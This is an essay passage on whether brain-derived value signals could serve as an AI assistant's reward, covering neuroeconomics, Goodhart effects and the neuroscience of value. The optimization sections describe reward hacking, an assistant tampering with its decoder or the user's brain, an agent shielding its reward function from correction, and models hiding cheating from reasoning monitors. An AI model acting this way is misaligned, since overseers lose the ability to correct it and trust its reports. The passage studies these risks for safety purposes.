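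In *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, Bernheim (2008) makes the same point with an example in which a malevolent authority secretly connects everyone to such machines and exploits them. The exploitation makes the example less useful as a test, because a reader may be horrified by the authority and still be unsure whether the people in the machines have bad lives.

The main reply to Nozick is that people refuse his experience machine because they prefer whatever they already have. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place inside a machine, and to say whether they would leave. About half chose to stay, even when their real life would be that of a rich artist in Monaco. If contact with reality mattered as much to people as Nozick thought, far more of them should have chosen to leave.

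This reply weakens the evidence from Nozick's example, since part of the refusal seems to be attachment to the familiar. But it doesn't remove the problem for hedonism. About half the students gave up a life they knew to live in the real world, and hedonists have to say that those students gained nothing by it unless the real world was also more pleasant. Hedonists can fairly add that people who refuse the machine may be wrong about what is good for them, but that is also a reason to distrust a signal that tracks choices.

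Nozick's machine provides the experience of the friendship or the novel. The assistant from the first section might not provide even that, because a value signal can rise at the mere prospect of either.

### The economists' dispute over brain data

Premise 2 does not fit standard welfare economics. Economists in this tradition judge whether a policy helps someone by whether it gives them more of what they would choose, provided their choices are consistent. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, a chapter first published in 2008. They argued that brain data are irrelevant to economics because economic models describe choices, not how the brain produces them.

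Bernheim, who shares many of their concerns, reconstructs the reasoning. Suppose an economist wants to know how a sales tax changes what people buy. If two theories of the brain predict the same purchases, the economist doesn't need to know which is true, and if their predictions differ, the economist can look at what people actually buy. A full model of the brain might eventually give the same answer, but it would take much more work, and most of its detail would be irrelevant to the question.

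Anyone who accepts this view need not worry that value signals and welfare might diverge, as long as the signals follow choices. But they have no reason to build the headset, since they could observe the choices directly.

Bernheim's own position is in between. He rejects what he calls "neural utilitarianism", the idea that welfare reduces to brain activity, and lists five things that researchers would have to do before they could calculate it:

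- find the regions where activity reflects well-being;
- make sure they had missed none, since physical sensations may be easier to detect than abstract emotions;
- filter out whatever else those regions do;
- combine the regions into one number;
- combine the numbers over time, for example by weighing tonight's pleasure against tomorrow's indigestion.

The last two questions may have no answer in the brain. Bernheim's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* suggests that people probably add up the different aspects of their experience only when they have to, such as when making a choice or answering a question about their well-being. If so, a sensor would have no running total to measure.

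Bernheim's objection to the first item is more basic. Researchers classify brain activity as pleasant only because people choose whatever produces it, or report pleasure while it occurs. If someone picks A over B every time, however the options are presented, and the brain measure favors B, Bernheim would assume that the measure misses something the person cares about. This seems right as a default, because a measure validated by choices and reports can't easily justify rejecting both.

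Bernheim does see two uses for brain data. One is to predict choices that nobody can make, such as how much someone would pay to prevent a particular oil spill. The other is to identify choices that deserve less weight because the person had the facts wrong. For example, someone might choose one option when they hear all the information aloud and another when part of it is in writing. If a scan showed damage to their visual system, it would make sense to rely on the choice they made when they heard everything.

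Bernheim and the economist Antonio Rangel apply this to addiction. A recovering alcoholic might drink whenever his friends do but, on any other day, gladly commit himself not to. Bernheim and Rangel argue that addictive drugs directly trigger the prediction errors that the brain uses to correct its forecasts of reward. However high the forecast climbs, the drug registers as better than expected, so the forecast never settles at the right level. They conclude that his choice to drink among friends is based on bad information, and that the commitment is the better guide to his welfare.

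On Robinson and Berridge's theory, the drinker may know exactly how little he will enjoy the drink and want it anyway. A rule that discounts misinformed choices would then not apply to him. Anyone siding with his commitment would have to judge that such urges don't count toward his welfare, and findings about dopamine don't establish that.

Fumagalli (2013), in *The Futile Search for True Utility*, is more skeptical than Bernheim. Economists already had two notions of utility: decision utility, a number that summarizes someone's choices, and experienced utility, which is how good the outcome feels. Some neuroeconomists hoped that a third, neural utility, would show which was the real one. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions*, finds Fumagalli's case compelling and summarizes it as the claim that the neural notion adds room for interpretation instead of making the other two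 more precise. The cocaine users' choices favored the low dose even though their reported experience did not, and a brain signal that matched those choices would not show that experience was the wrong standard. Fumagalli has also argued that even an accurate neural measure could not directly settle questions of welfare.

### What brain data can and cannot identify

Zhu turns this dispute into a set of rules. Brain data can inform a judgment about someone's welfare only under four conditions:

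- **Valid measurement.** The signal tracks the intended quantity across many tasks, other quantities do not explain it equally well, and it is stable between people and settings or varies in ways that researchers have modeled.
- **An identifiable model.** Researchers have ruled out rival models of the person's decisions that would lead to different conclusions about welfare, or have openly acknowledged them.
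- **A stated criterion.** They say what they are counting as welfare, and defend it.
- **A legitimate use.** They explain how an institution would apply the result, including how it would handle privacy, fairness and uncertainty.

Brain data help most with the second condition. Zhu's main example is teenage smoking. According to one model, rational addiction, the smoker weighs all the future consequences and finds smoking worth it, so there is no mistake to correct. In the rival model, cues such as a friend's cigarette temporarily push long-term concerns aside. Both models can predict that the same teenagers start smoking, react the same way to an expected price rise, and later say they want to quit, so choices alone can't show which model is right.

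Brain recordings might. The probability of seeing a particular set of choices and recordings under a model is a product:

P(choices, recordings | model) = P(choices | model) × P(recordings | choices, model)

The first factor is the same for both models, since they fit the choices equally well. The second differs because the models imply different prediction errors and therefore predict different brain signals for those choices. The comparison is fair only if researchers test both models on the same task and decide in advance what kind of relationship between signal and prediction error they will allow. If they assume only that a larger error gives a larger signal, they can use the order of the signals but not their size. Zhu thinks existing studies of adolescents don't meet these requirements, so researchers can't yet tell the two models apart.

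Suppose better studies favored the cue model. In Zhu's version, the utility a person acts on is a mixture:

U = λ·u_L + (1 − λ)·u_S

Here u_L is the value of the act to the person's long-run self, u_S is its value to the short-run self, and λ is the weight on the long run, which drops when a cue appears. Suppose a cigarette is worth −4 in the long run and +6 in the short run. With λ at 0.8, the total is −3.2 + 1.2 = −2, and the person declines. If a friend lights up and λ falls to 0.3, the total is −1.2 + 4.2 = +3, and the person smokes. A perfect decoder of U would now give the cigarette a positive value.

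Keeping cigarettes out of sight would help this person if judged by u_L but not if judged by u_S. The recordings can reveal all three quantities without showing which one is the person's welfare, because whoever evaluates the policy chooses between u_L and u_S. That choice doesn't affect the smoker's behavior or brain activity, so the probability of any given recording is the same whichever standard the evaluator adopts. This is Zhu's central result, and it holds for any amount of data and any quality of sensor.

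Governments already make such choices without brain scans. The United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 restricts tobacco sales by date of birth, and officials justified it by the deaths and disease it would prevent. Zhu breaks the four conditions into a six-step checklist and finds that brain evidence could have strengthened two steps: checking that the signal means what researchers think it means, and distinguishing between the two models of smoking. Zhu acknowledges that the checklist has not been tested on any body of published research.

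### Adding readings from different people

A system that serves many users has a further problem, because it has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Zhu notes that, even on favorable assumptions, brain data reveal subjective value only up to an unknown scale and starting point. Each person's reading is something like a + b·V, where V is subjective value and both the starting point a and the scale b are unknown.

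Suppose Ana and Ben are sharing a dinner, and the assistant picks the dish with the higher total:

| | Curry | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's reading | 8 | 5 |
| Ben's reading | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 10 |
| Total if Ben's scale is doubled | 14 | 15 |

Doubling Ben's numbers changes nothing about Ben, who still prefers pizza and would make all the same choices, but the assistant now picks pizza instead of curry. The unknown starting point doesn't affect this decision, since adding 3 to all of Ben's readings would raise the totals for curry and pizza equally. It would matter if the assistant were comparing how well off Ana and Ben are, perhaps to help the worse-off one first.

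Even more precise recordings of value signals would not be enough to measure welfare. Petracca describes experiments in which neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) adapt to the range of values on offer. Imagine a neuron that can increase its firing rate by up to 20 spikes a second. If the rewards on offer run from $0 to $2, an extra dollar could add 10 spikes a second, but if they run from $0 to $20, it could add only one. Someone used to cheap dinners might show a larger response to a small improvement than someone used to expensive ones, and the recording alone would not show whether the person with the larger response also gained more.

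Developers could compare different people's readings only by assuming an exchange rate between them. They could rescale everyone's readings to run from 0 to 1, but that assumes the difference between the worst and best outcomes matters equally to everyone. In a choice of dinner, it would give someone who barely cares what they eat the same stake as someone with a severe allergy. Or they could convert readings into dollars by matching them to bids, as in the snack auctions. Rich people would then tend to count for more, because they can bid more for the same benefit.

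They would also have to assume that adding is the right way to combine different people's signals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that the sum of many people's preferences may not track their combined welfare, and lists alternatives such as giving priority to those who are worse off or seeking principles that everyone affected could accept. A simple sum would let a large gain for one user outweigh serious harm to another, and when users' interests conflicted, it would usually favor a user whose brain happened to give strong readings.

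## The case that a measured target fails when it is optimized

Even if brain readings tracked welfare well in ordinary life, so that dinners with higher readings were usually better for the person, AI safety researchers would still have a reason not to maximize them. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. An assistant that searches for the highest reading ends up with unusual options, for which the reading is most likely to be a poor guide to value.

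The decoder's reading can fail to match a dish's value to the person in three ways. The assistant may pick dishes whose value the decoder happens to overestimate. It may find or create options so unlike the ones engineers used to fit the decoder that a high reading no longer indicates high value. Or it may tamper with the decoder, the headset or the person's brain, so that an ordinary dinner gives a high reading.

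### Selecting for measurement error

Even a decoder with no overall bias gives some dishes too high a number and others too low a number. The dish at the top of the list is more likely to be one of the overrated ones. A simple model shows how much this matters:

reading = value + error

Assume that value and error both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and that the error averages zero and has nothing to do with the value. Let r be the correlation between reading and value. If someone picks two dishes at random, the chance that the better one also has the higher reading is:

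accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With real brain recordings, researchers have achieved an accuracy of 68.2%, which gives an r of about 0.54. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in readings that comes from real differences in value, here about 29%. The same share applies to any dish the assistant picks for its reading:

expected value above average = r² × reading above average

So about 29% of the apparent gain is real, and the rest is error. The table shows the expected gains when the assistant picks the dish with the highest reading from increasingly large sets. Gains are in standard deviations of the dishes' true values, a measure of how much those values typically differ.

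| Dishes searched | Gain in reading | Gain in value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 7.1 | 2.1 |

When the dish with the highest reading is chosen from 1,000, the predicted gain is 6.0 units, but the person gains only 1.8. A perfect decoder would have led to a gain of 3.2. The overestimate does harm when the chosen dish has a downside. For example, if getting it takes an hour's drive that the person values at −3 units, the predicted net gain is 3, but the person ends up about 1.2 units worse off.

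Still, this model is fairly favorable to the proposal. If the dishes all cost the same, a longer search always helps the person, though the real gain is smaller than the measured one. The 29% figure may also be too low, because researchers usually score a decoder against people's choices, which are themselves a noisy guide to value. Some of the decoder's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes by the person choosing.

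### Rare, very large errors

The reassuring part of the model depends on normally distributed errors, which are almost never enormous. Suppose instead that one recording in 1,000 goes badly wrong, perhaps because the user clenched their jaw, and that this adds between 50 and 500 units to the reading, whatever the dish. The other readings still have normally distributed errors.

| Dishes searched | Gain in value, normal errors only | Gain in value, with rare large errors |
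|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | about 0 |

Among 1,000 dishes, there is a 63% chance that at least one recording went wrong. If one did, the assistant picks that dish for its very high reading, though it is no better on average than a dish picked at random. With 10,000 dishes, a bad recording is almost certain. An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the fault. Only about one pair of dishes in 500 includes a bad recording, so the decoder's accuracy on pairs would fall only slightly below 68.2%.

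Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call an error heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger, though the proof needs a slightly stronger definition. Suppose that the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the value, that values have a finite average, and that extreme values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. Then, as the assistant requires higher readings, the expected value of what it picks falls back to the average across all options. If instead extreme errors are rare enough and independent of the value, and value has no upper limit, the expected value keeps rising.

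The independence assumption matters as much as the tails. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, a decoder reads a dish's value exactly unless the dish is within 1 unit of the average, in which case its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of value and are never heavy-tailed. Yet a reading of 6 almost always comes from a near-average dish with a large error, because dishes truly worth 6 are far rarer. The expected value of the dish with the highest reading stays below 1, however high that reading is.

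Evidence from chatbot training suggests that this kind of dependence is common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimized harder against an imitation, the score from the original rose and then fell. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. Light-tailed errors unrelated to quality should not have caused the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues therefore think that the errors most likely depend on quality, and that answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes also tend to be bad.

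Nobody seems to know what a brain decoder's extreme errors look like. Researchers would have to collect a very large number of recordings to find out, because a good average result doesn't reveal those errors, as the jaw-clench example shows.

### Options unlike the ones the decoder learned from

So far the assistant has been choosing from a fixed list, but a more capable system can generate its own options. Several teams have already done something similar with brain responses. They fit a model that predicts brain activity from an image or a sentence, search for the input with the most extreme predicted response, and then show it to an animal or a person to test whether the brain responds as predicted.

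According to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used computer-designed images in 2019 to push neurons in monkeys' visual systems beyond the activity that natural images had produced. They started from artificial neural networks trained on more than a million labeled images. Bashivan hoped that a good model of the neurons involved in emotion could one day help to treat mood disorders (Medical Xpress, 2019).

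Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, did the same with language. They scanned five people with fMRI as they read 1,000 six-word sentences, and averaged the responses of the five readers' language areas to each sentence. They then fitted a model to predict this average from the internal activity of the language model GPT2-XL. They searched about 1.8 million existing sentences for the 250 with the highest predictions and the 250 with the lowest, and showed these to new people. In a further test, they altered random sentences step by step to raise or lower the prediction.

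| How the researchers got and showed the sentences | New participants | "High" sentences, compared with ordinary ones | "Low" sentences, compared with ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched existing text, shown one at a time | 3 | 85.7% higher | 97.5% lower |
| Searched existing text, shown in blocks | 4 | 12.9% higher | 56.6% lower |
| Altered random sentences | 2 | 57% higher | No reduction |

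The size of the effect depends a lot on the procedure, and the groups were tiny. But the search found sentences that strongly changed the response, even though the model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with actual responses to ordinary sentences.

These sentences also illustrate two ways a target can fail. The altered "low" sentences failed because the prediction was wrong. Many of them were more like lists of words than sentences, and the model had never been trained on anything similar. The "high" sentences did increase the response, but they would have failed if anyone had been using the response to measure good writing. One of them was "Turin loves me not, nor will." Language areas respond more to surprising, ungrammatical and implausible sentences. Among ordinary sentences, a strong response might seem to indicate rich and demanding prose, but an optimizer that maximized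 the response would produce something close to gibberish.

Later experiments with images had more mixed results. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) found that synthetic images produced stronger responses than the best natural ones in two brain regions, which respond to faces and bodies. Images designed for a particular person also worked better on that person than images designed for the group or for someone else. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), images designed for a region generally produced more activity there than images designed for other regions, but the difference was statistically clear in only three of the five regions tested for one participant and one of the five for the other. *NEvo* (2026) extends the method to video by evolving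 text prompts over many generations, keeping those whose videos have the highest predicted brain response.

The experiment closest to this question targeted the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) started with 65 natural images expected to have almost no effect on the amygdala and altered them to raise its predicted response. Most of the altered images showed faces with strong expressions. In six new people, the altered images produced clearly more amygdala activity than the originals, but no more than the 65 best natural images. Altering images to lower the response had no clear effect.

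Parts of the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) also responded more to the altered faces than to the best natural images. Chen and colleagues suggest that the brain may have been working harder to recognize pictures that looked slightly unnatural. If that is right, a decoder that used OFC activity to measure value could have scored the altered faces higher because they looked unnatural.

These experiments show that an optimizer can change brain activity through the senses alone, without electrodes and with a mediocre model, and that it may succeed by finding features nobody had in mind. But none of them tried to raise a signal of subjective value, and the strongest results come from areas for vision and language, where researchers can predict responses unusually well. They don't show that a computer can already design a dinner menu that pushes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) beyond its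 natural range.

### Tampering with the signal

An assistant could also leave the menu alone and change how the dinner gets its number. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal account of when this would pay. Their model distinguishes the reward an agent observes from the reward its designers intended:

observed reward = R(s_t; θ_t)
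intended reward = R(s_t; θ*)

Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, such as which dinner the user ate. The settings of the reward function running at that time are θ_t, and the settings the designers wanted are θ*. A standard agent tries to maximize the sum of observed rewards, so it has an incentive to tamper with θ_t if it can change those settings and the change would raise that sum.

Suppose an honest assistant gets a reading of 7 for each of 30 dinners, for a total of 210. It could instead spend the first evening, with no dinner and no reading, trying to edit the decoder so that every later dinner reads 10. Success would bring 29 × 10 = 290. If the attempt fails, the developers shut the assistant down and it gets nothing. With a probability q of success, tampering pays when:

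290q > 210, or q > 72%

An assistant with a 50% chance of editing the file successfully would do better to cook dinner. If an upgrade raised that chance to 80%, it would do better to edit the file, even though its goal had not changed. Its good behavior before the upgrade would therefore be no evidence against an incentive to edit the file.

One remedy is to make the agent judge future outcomes by its current reward function. Under today's decoder, the dinners after the edit are still worth 7 each, so the agent would lose one dinner by making the edit and gain nothing. But an agent that foresees how a different reward function would change its later behavior then has a reason to protect the current one, including from its own developers. In a small grid world described by Everitt and colleagues, an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that mistakenly rewards rocks.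 An agent that protects its reward function avoids the user who would correct the mistake, and keeps collecting rocks. If the agent instead plans as though its reward function will never change, it neither seeks nor avoids the correction, and ends up collecting diamonds.

This second design comes with a guarantee only under certain assumptions, including that the reward function is private to the agent, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. A reward function stored in a file on a server may meet this condition, but one in a person's brain does not, because what people value affects what they do. If the reward function is partly in the user's brain, the guarantee no longer applies, and the assistant could gain by changing what the user wants.

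An agent can also tamper with the information that reaches the reward function. In another version of the grid world, the agent covers its camera with pictures of diamonds. An assistant could do the equivalent by feeding false voltages to the headset. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's best estimate of the state of the world, so that the agent gains nothing by fooling a sensor.

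That would work against false voltages, since the assistant would know the brain activity was not real, but not against a stimulant in the curry, which really does raise the activity. If the developers have defined the task as raising brain activity, the assistant has done what they asked. To call it tampering, they would have to say what the activity was supposed to indicate, and a reward function that contains only the activity leaves that out.

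The analysis covers agents that act in the same world where their rewards come from, so it applies to an assistant that lives with its user. It applies less to Donoso's plan to record only the raters, because a chatbot in training would have far less opportunity to tamper with the headset. The chatbot could still learn to write answers that excite raters' brains for reasons other than the quality of the answers.

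Experiments at OpenAI suggest that penalizing signs of tampering can teach a model to hide them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding tasks and penalized it when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. The reasoning had been useful evidence of cheating before it was optimized, but with enough of this training, the model learned to leave the intention out while it went on cheating. A brain-based warning sign, such as a stress reading that lowers an assistant's score, might lose its usefulness in the same way if the assistant learned which kinds of pressure don't show up as stress.

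### Limiting the search

The most natural reply is to limit how hard the AI searches. In the table with rare large errors, choosing from 100 dishes works better than choosing from 10 or 1,000. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about much more powerful systems. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI that maximizes a fixed, imperfect measure of outcomes does worse than one acting at random, because extreme outcomes require competence. Under the same conditions, limiting the AI's capability by the right amount produces good results. An assistant that can only order from local restaurants is probably closer to that safe range than one that also controls the user's friendships, news and medication.

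But how much is the right amount? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect it to the amount of data. In their model, the largest possible gain in true reward is:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K measures how far optimization has moved the system from its original behavior, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, p is the share of possible answers relevant to any one request, and σ is the spread of true rewards. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the ceiling, and more data raises it very slowly. If p is 1, the ceiling is 3.9σ with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ with a million. The model treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, which is too pessimistic for dishes that share ingredients. Still, the predicted pattern fitted well when Aouad and colleagues trained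 reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Comparisons from brain recordings are much more expensive to collect than comparisons from clicks.

In those experiments, the researchers found the best stopping point by checking the true reward, which came from a larger model. There is no such model of a person's welfare. Developers could stop early, but they would have to guess when.

Developers usually limit optimization with a penalty for straying from earlier behavior, the last term in Donoso's formula. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one answer in a million has a reading of 10,000 because of a fault. If the system learns to give such answers once in 1,000 requests, its average reading rises by about 10, but its behavior hardly changes. On the standard measure of divergence, the change is about a thousandth as large as that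 from always picking the best of 1,000 answers. Developers could cap the readings to prevent this, but the system would then ignore differences beyond the cap. If the scale stops at −10, a dinner that causes a severe allergic reaction may count the same as a very unpleasant one.

### Retraining the decoder

Developers could also record the user's response to the dishes the assistant picks, and refit the decoder. This works well for errors that vary from one recording to the next, such as a jaw clench, which is unlikely to happen twice. In the first table, the dish with the highest reading out of 1,000 was 6.0 above average. If the same dish were recorded again with a fresh error, its reading would average about 1.8, its true value.

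Retraining also extends the decoder to unfamiliar options. Chen and colleagues found from new scans that their designed images did not outperform natural ones, which they could not have learned from their computer predictions alone.

A second recording does not remove errors that repeat. If a picture raises the reading because it is odd, it may well do so again. To correct that error, engineers need an independent measure of what the picture is worth to the person, such as a bid. They are then relying again on the reports and choices that brain data were supposed to improve on, and the bids must stay free of the assistant's influence. Each round of correction also produces a new decoder with new faults that the optimizer can exploit, so a person would have to keep supplying recordings for as long as the assistant kept improving.

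### Penalizing uncertainty

The last reply is to make the assistant avoid options unlike those the decoder was trained on. Engineers can fit several decoders, whose scores tend to differ on unfamiliar options, and subtract a penalty for those differences from the average score. Suppose five decoders score a curry at 9, 9, 8, 9 and 9, and a strange new dish at 15, 4, 14, 3 and 14. The new dish has the higher average, 10 against 8.8. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 8.4 for the curry and 4.7 for the new dish, so the assistant orders the curry.

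This penalty addresses options unlike the ones the decoder learned from, and it makes the assistant more cautious when data are scarce, but the user may never find out that they would have loved the strange dish. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of a 2023 paper on chatbots that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Decoders fitted to the same recordings and the same bids tend to share their mistakes. If all five treat surprise as value, they will give a surprising dish similarly high scores, and the penalty will be close to zero.

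## Whether the brain has one value signal

A decoder can recover the value of a curry only if the brain gives the curry a value. Many neuroeconomists think it does, and that people compare curries, films and evenings with friends on a single scale, called the common currency. Others think people usually choose in some other way, and that so-called value signals reflect something else that correlates with choice.

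Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defines a common currency as a single continuous scale that shows how much better one option is than another, as well as how they rank. For example, if curry, pizza and salad are worth 8, 7 and 1 to someone, the numbers show that the person slightly prefers curry to pizza and strongly prefers pizza to salad. An assistant would need to know the size of these differences to judge whether a slightly better dinner is worth missing a much better film.

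### Monkeys choosing between juices

The best-known evidence comes from Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad, who in 2006 recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) while monkeys chose between juices offered in varying amounts. They inferred the juices' relative value from the choices. For example, if a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple.

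Padoa-Schioppa and his colleagues found three groups of neurons, according to Washington University in St. Louis, where he has his laboratory. "Offer value" cells track the value of one of the juices on offer, "chosen value" cells track the value of the juice the monkey chooses, and "chosen juice" cells indicate which juice it chooses. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa treat the first group as the input to the decision and the other two as its output. The firing did not depend on where each juice appeared or how the monkey moved.

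The 2006 data contain strong evidence against the idea that these neurons respond to a physical feature of the juice, such as sweetness or volume. McDannald, Esber and colleagues (2014) had suggested this explanation for several studies, then published a correction pointing to that evidence. If a monkey values one drop of grape juice as much as three drops of apple, the response of a neuron that tracks value should change three times as much with each extra drop of grape as with each extra drop of apple. This ratio should differ for pairs of juices with different relative values, and across sessions it did rise and fall with the relative values the monkeys placed on the juices.

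Value can also change while the reward stays the same, which gives another test. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, let monkeys choose between bundles of two rewards. As the monkeys consumed more, they tired of some rewards faster than others, and OFC responses declined as their choices changed.

### Changing choices by stimulating or silencing the OFC

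These recordings can't show that the signals cause choices. To test whether they do, Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues in 2020 passed current through the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys as they chose between juices. According to WashU Medicine's summary, a weak current shifted the monkeys' choices in a predictable direction, and a strong current made their choices more erratic.

The prediction about weak currents relied on range adaptation, the rescaling of OFC neurons that also makes different people's readings hard to compare. Suppose the grape neurons use 20 spikes to cover a range of 10 units of value, so each spike stands for 0.5 units. The apple neurons use 20 spikes to cover 4 units, so each spike stands for 0.2. If the current adds four spikes to each group, it adds 2 units to grape but only 0.8 to apple, and the monkey should choose grape more often.

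Over 96 sessions, choices tended to shift toward the juice with the wider range. In 33 cases the researchers ran two sessions back to back, keeping the same juices and leaving the electrode in place, and changed only the ranges. The shift usually changed as predicted. This would be hard to explain if the neurons only registered a decision already made in another region.

Experiments that switch off the OFC in rodents have given less consistent results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found no effect on rats' choices, and had earlier found none after inactivating the lateral part. The inactivation did work, since it disrupted the same rats' behavior in another task. But Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that silencing the lateral orbital area made choices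 between juices erratic. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both the OFC and part of the striatum to make economic choices.

Experience may explain some of the conflict. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, review experiments in which well-trained rats chose normally between familiar foods with the OFC switched off. But feeding these rats one of the foods beforehand didn't change their choices as it usually would. The rats also took longer to settle on a preference between foods they had never seen paired. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the OFC represents the structure of a situation, and that animals need it to make choices when they have to work out a value they haven't already learned. If that's right, when someone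 orders the same curry every Friday, their OFC might track the curry's value but play little part in the choice.

Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine that the same circuit probably underlies choices between dishes, investments, election candidates, careers and spouses. The stimulation experiment is good evidence that the circuit underlies choices between juices, but nobody has done anything comparable for a choice of career.

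### One scale for food, faces and money

Most of the human evidence comes from fMRI. Sripada highlights findings that activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) rises with the expected value of what is on offer, whether that is food, attractive faces, money, consumer goods, social rewards or moral outcomes. This activity also predicts how people trade one kind of good for another. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (Walasek and Brown, 2023) cites an experiment in which activity at the back of the vmPFC and orbitofrontal cortex tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for a look at attractive faces.

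*The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined 206 published fMRI studies. According to the summary on NeuroVault (2015), a repository of brain maps, activity in the vmPFC and the front of the ventral striatum mostly rose with subjective value. This pattern held for both money and basic rewards, when people faced a decision and when they received the outcome.

The 206 studies measured value in many different ways, which could make their combined results less precise. *Economic value in the Brain*, by Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, therefore included only studies that used Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auctions, a bidding procedure that rewards honest bids. Across 24 such studies with 731 participants, it reports that even with this strict definition of value, higher bids went with more activity in several regions, including the ventral striatum on both sides, the right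 dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the right inferior frontal gyrus.

Overlap on a brain map is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each fMRI measurement covers a block of tissue with a huge number of neurons. One group of neurons for food and another for money could sit side by side in the same block. Cross-category decoding is a better test. Researchers fit a decoder to responses to one kind of good, such as snacks, then test it on another, such as money. If the brain uses separate codes, the decoder should do no better than chance. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (Zhang, Fanning and colleagues, 2017) cites two studies in which patterns in the vmPFC predicted value or preferences across categories.

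### Separating value from salience

Those two studies used only rewards, so salience could also explain their results. Salience is how important something is, whether good or bad, and salient things attract attention and prepare the body to act. Winning $100 is both more valuable and more salient than winning $1. Researchers can separate value from salience by using a painful shock, which has low value but high salience.

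Zhang and colleagues scanned 18 people while shapes on a screen warned them of a possible pleasant face, electric shock, monetary gain or monetary loss, each at four levels. Participants rated how pleasant each warning was from 1 to 9. The team used the rating as the measure of value, and its squared distance from the neutral point as the measure of salience:

salience = (rating − 5)²

Ratings of 1 and 9 both give a salience of 16, while a neutral 5 gives zero. Activity in the vmPFC tracked value and showed no clear effect of salience. The ventral striatum tracked both, while the anterior insula and some other areas tracked only salience. The ventral striatum also differs from the medial prefrontal cortex in forecasting what large groups will choose.

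This helps the case for a vmPFC decoder, though 18 people are too few to rule out a small effect of salience. It weakens the case for a decoder of the ventral striatum. If, for illustration, that decoder's reading were the rating plus half the salience, a neutral evening would score 5 and the threat of a strong shock would score 1 + 8 = 9. An assistant that maximized the reading would then choose to frighten its user over giving them a neutral evening.

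Activity patterns in both regions also carried information about which category of outcome was coming. If most foods in a decoder's training data were valued more highly than most films, the decoder might partly learn to detect food.

### Hayden and Niv's case against a common currency

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv accept that activity in many brain areas correlates with value, but deny that this shows people choose using a common currency. They say the brain may be able to calculate values when it has to, but people probably don't make most decisions this way.

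Their most basic objection is that researchers infer value from choices, which also reflect other things, such as a tendency to press the same button again or to favor whatever one has looked at longest. Experimenters have changed people's preferences by drawing attention to an item, which presumably does not change what the item is worth. Even if a neuron's activity matched someone's choices perfectly, a researcher who wanted to show that it represents value and not just preference would need a case where the two differ and the activity matches value. But preference is the only measure of value, a difficulty Hayden and Niv call the "neuroeconomic relativity problem".

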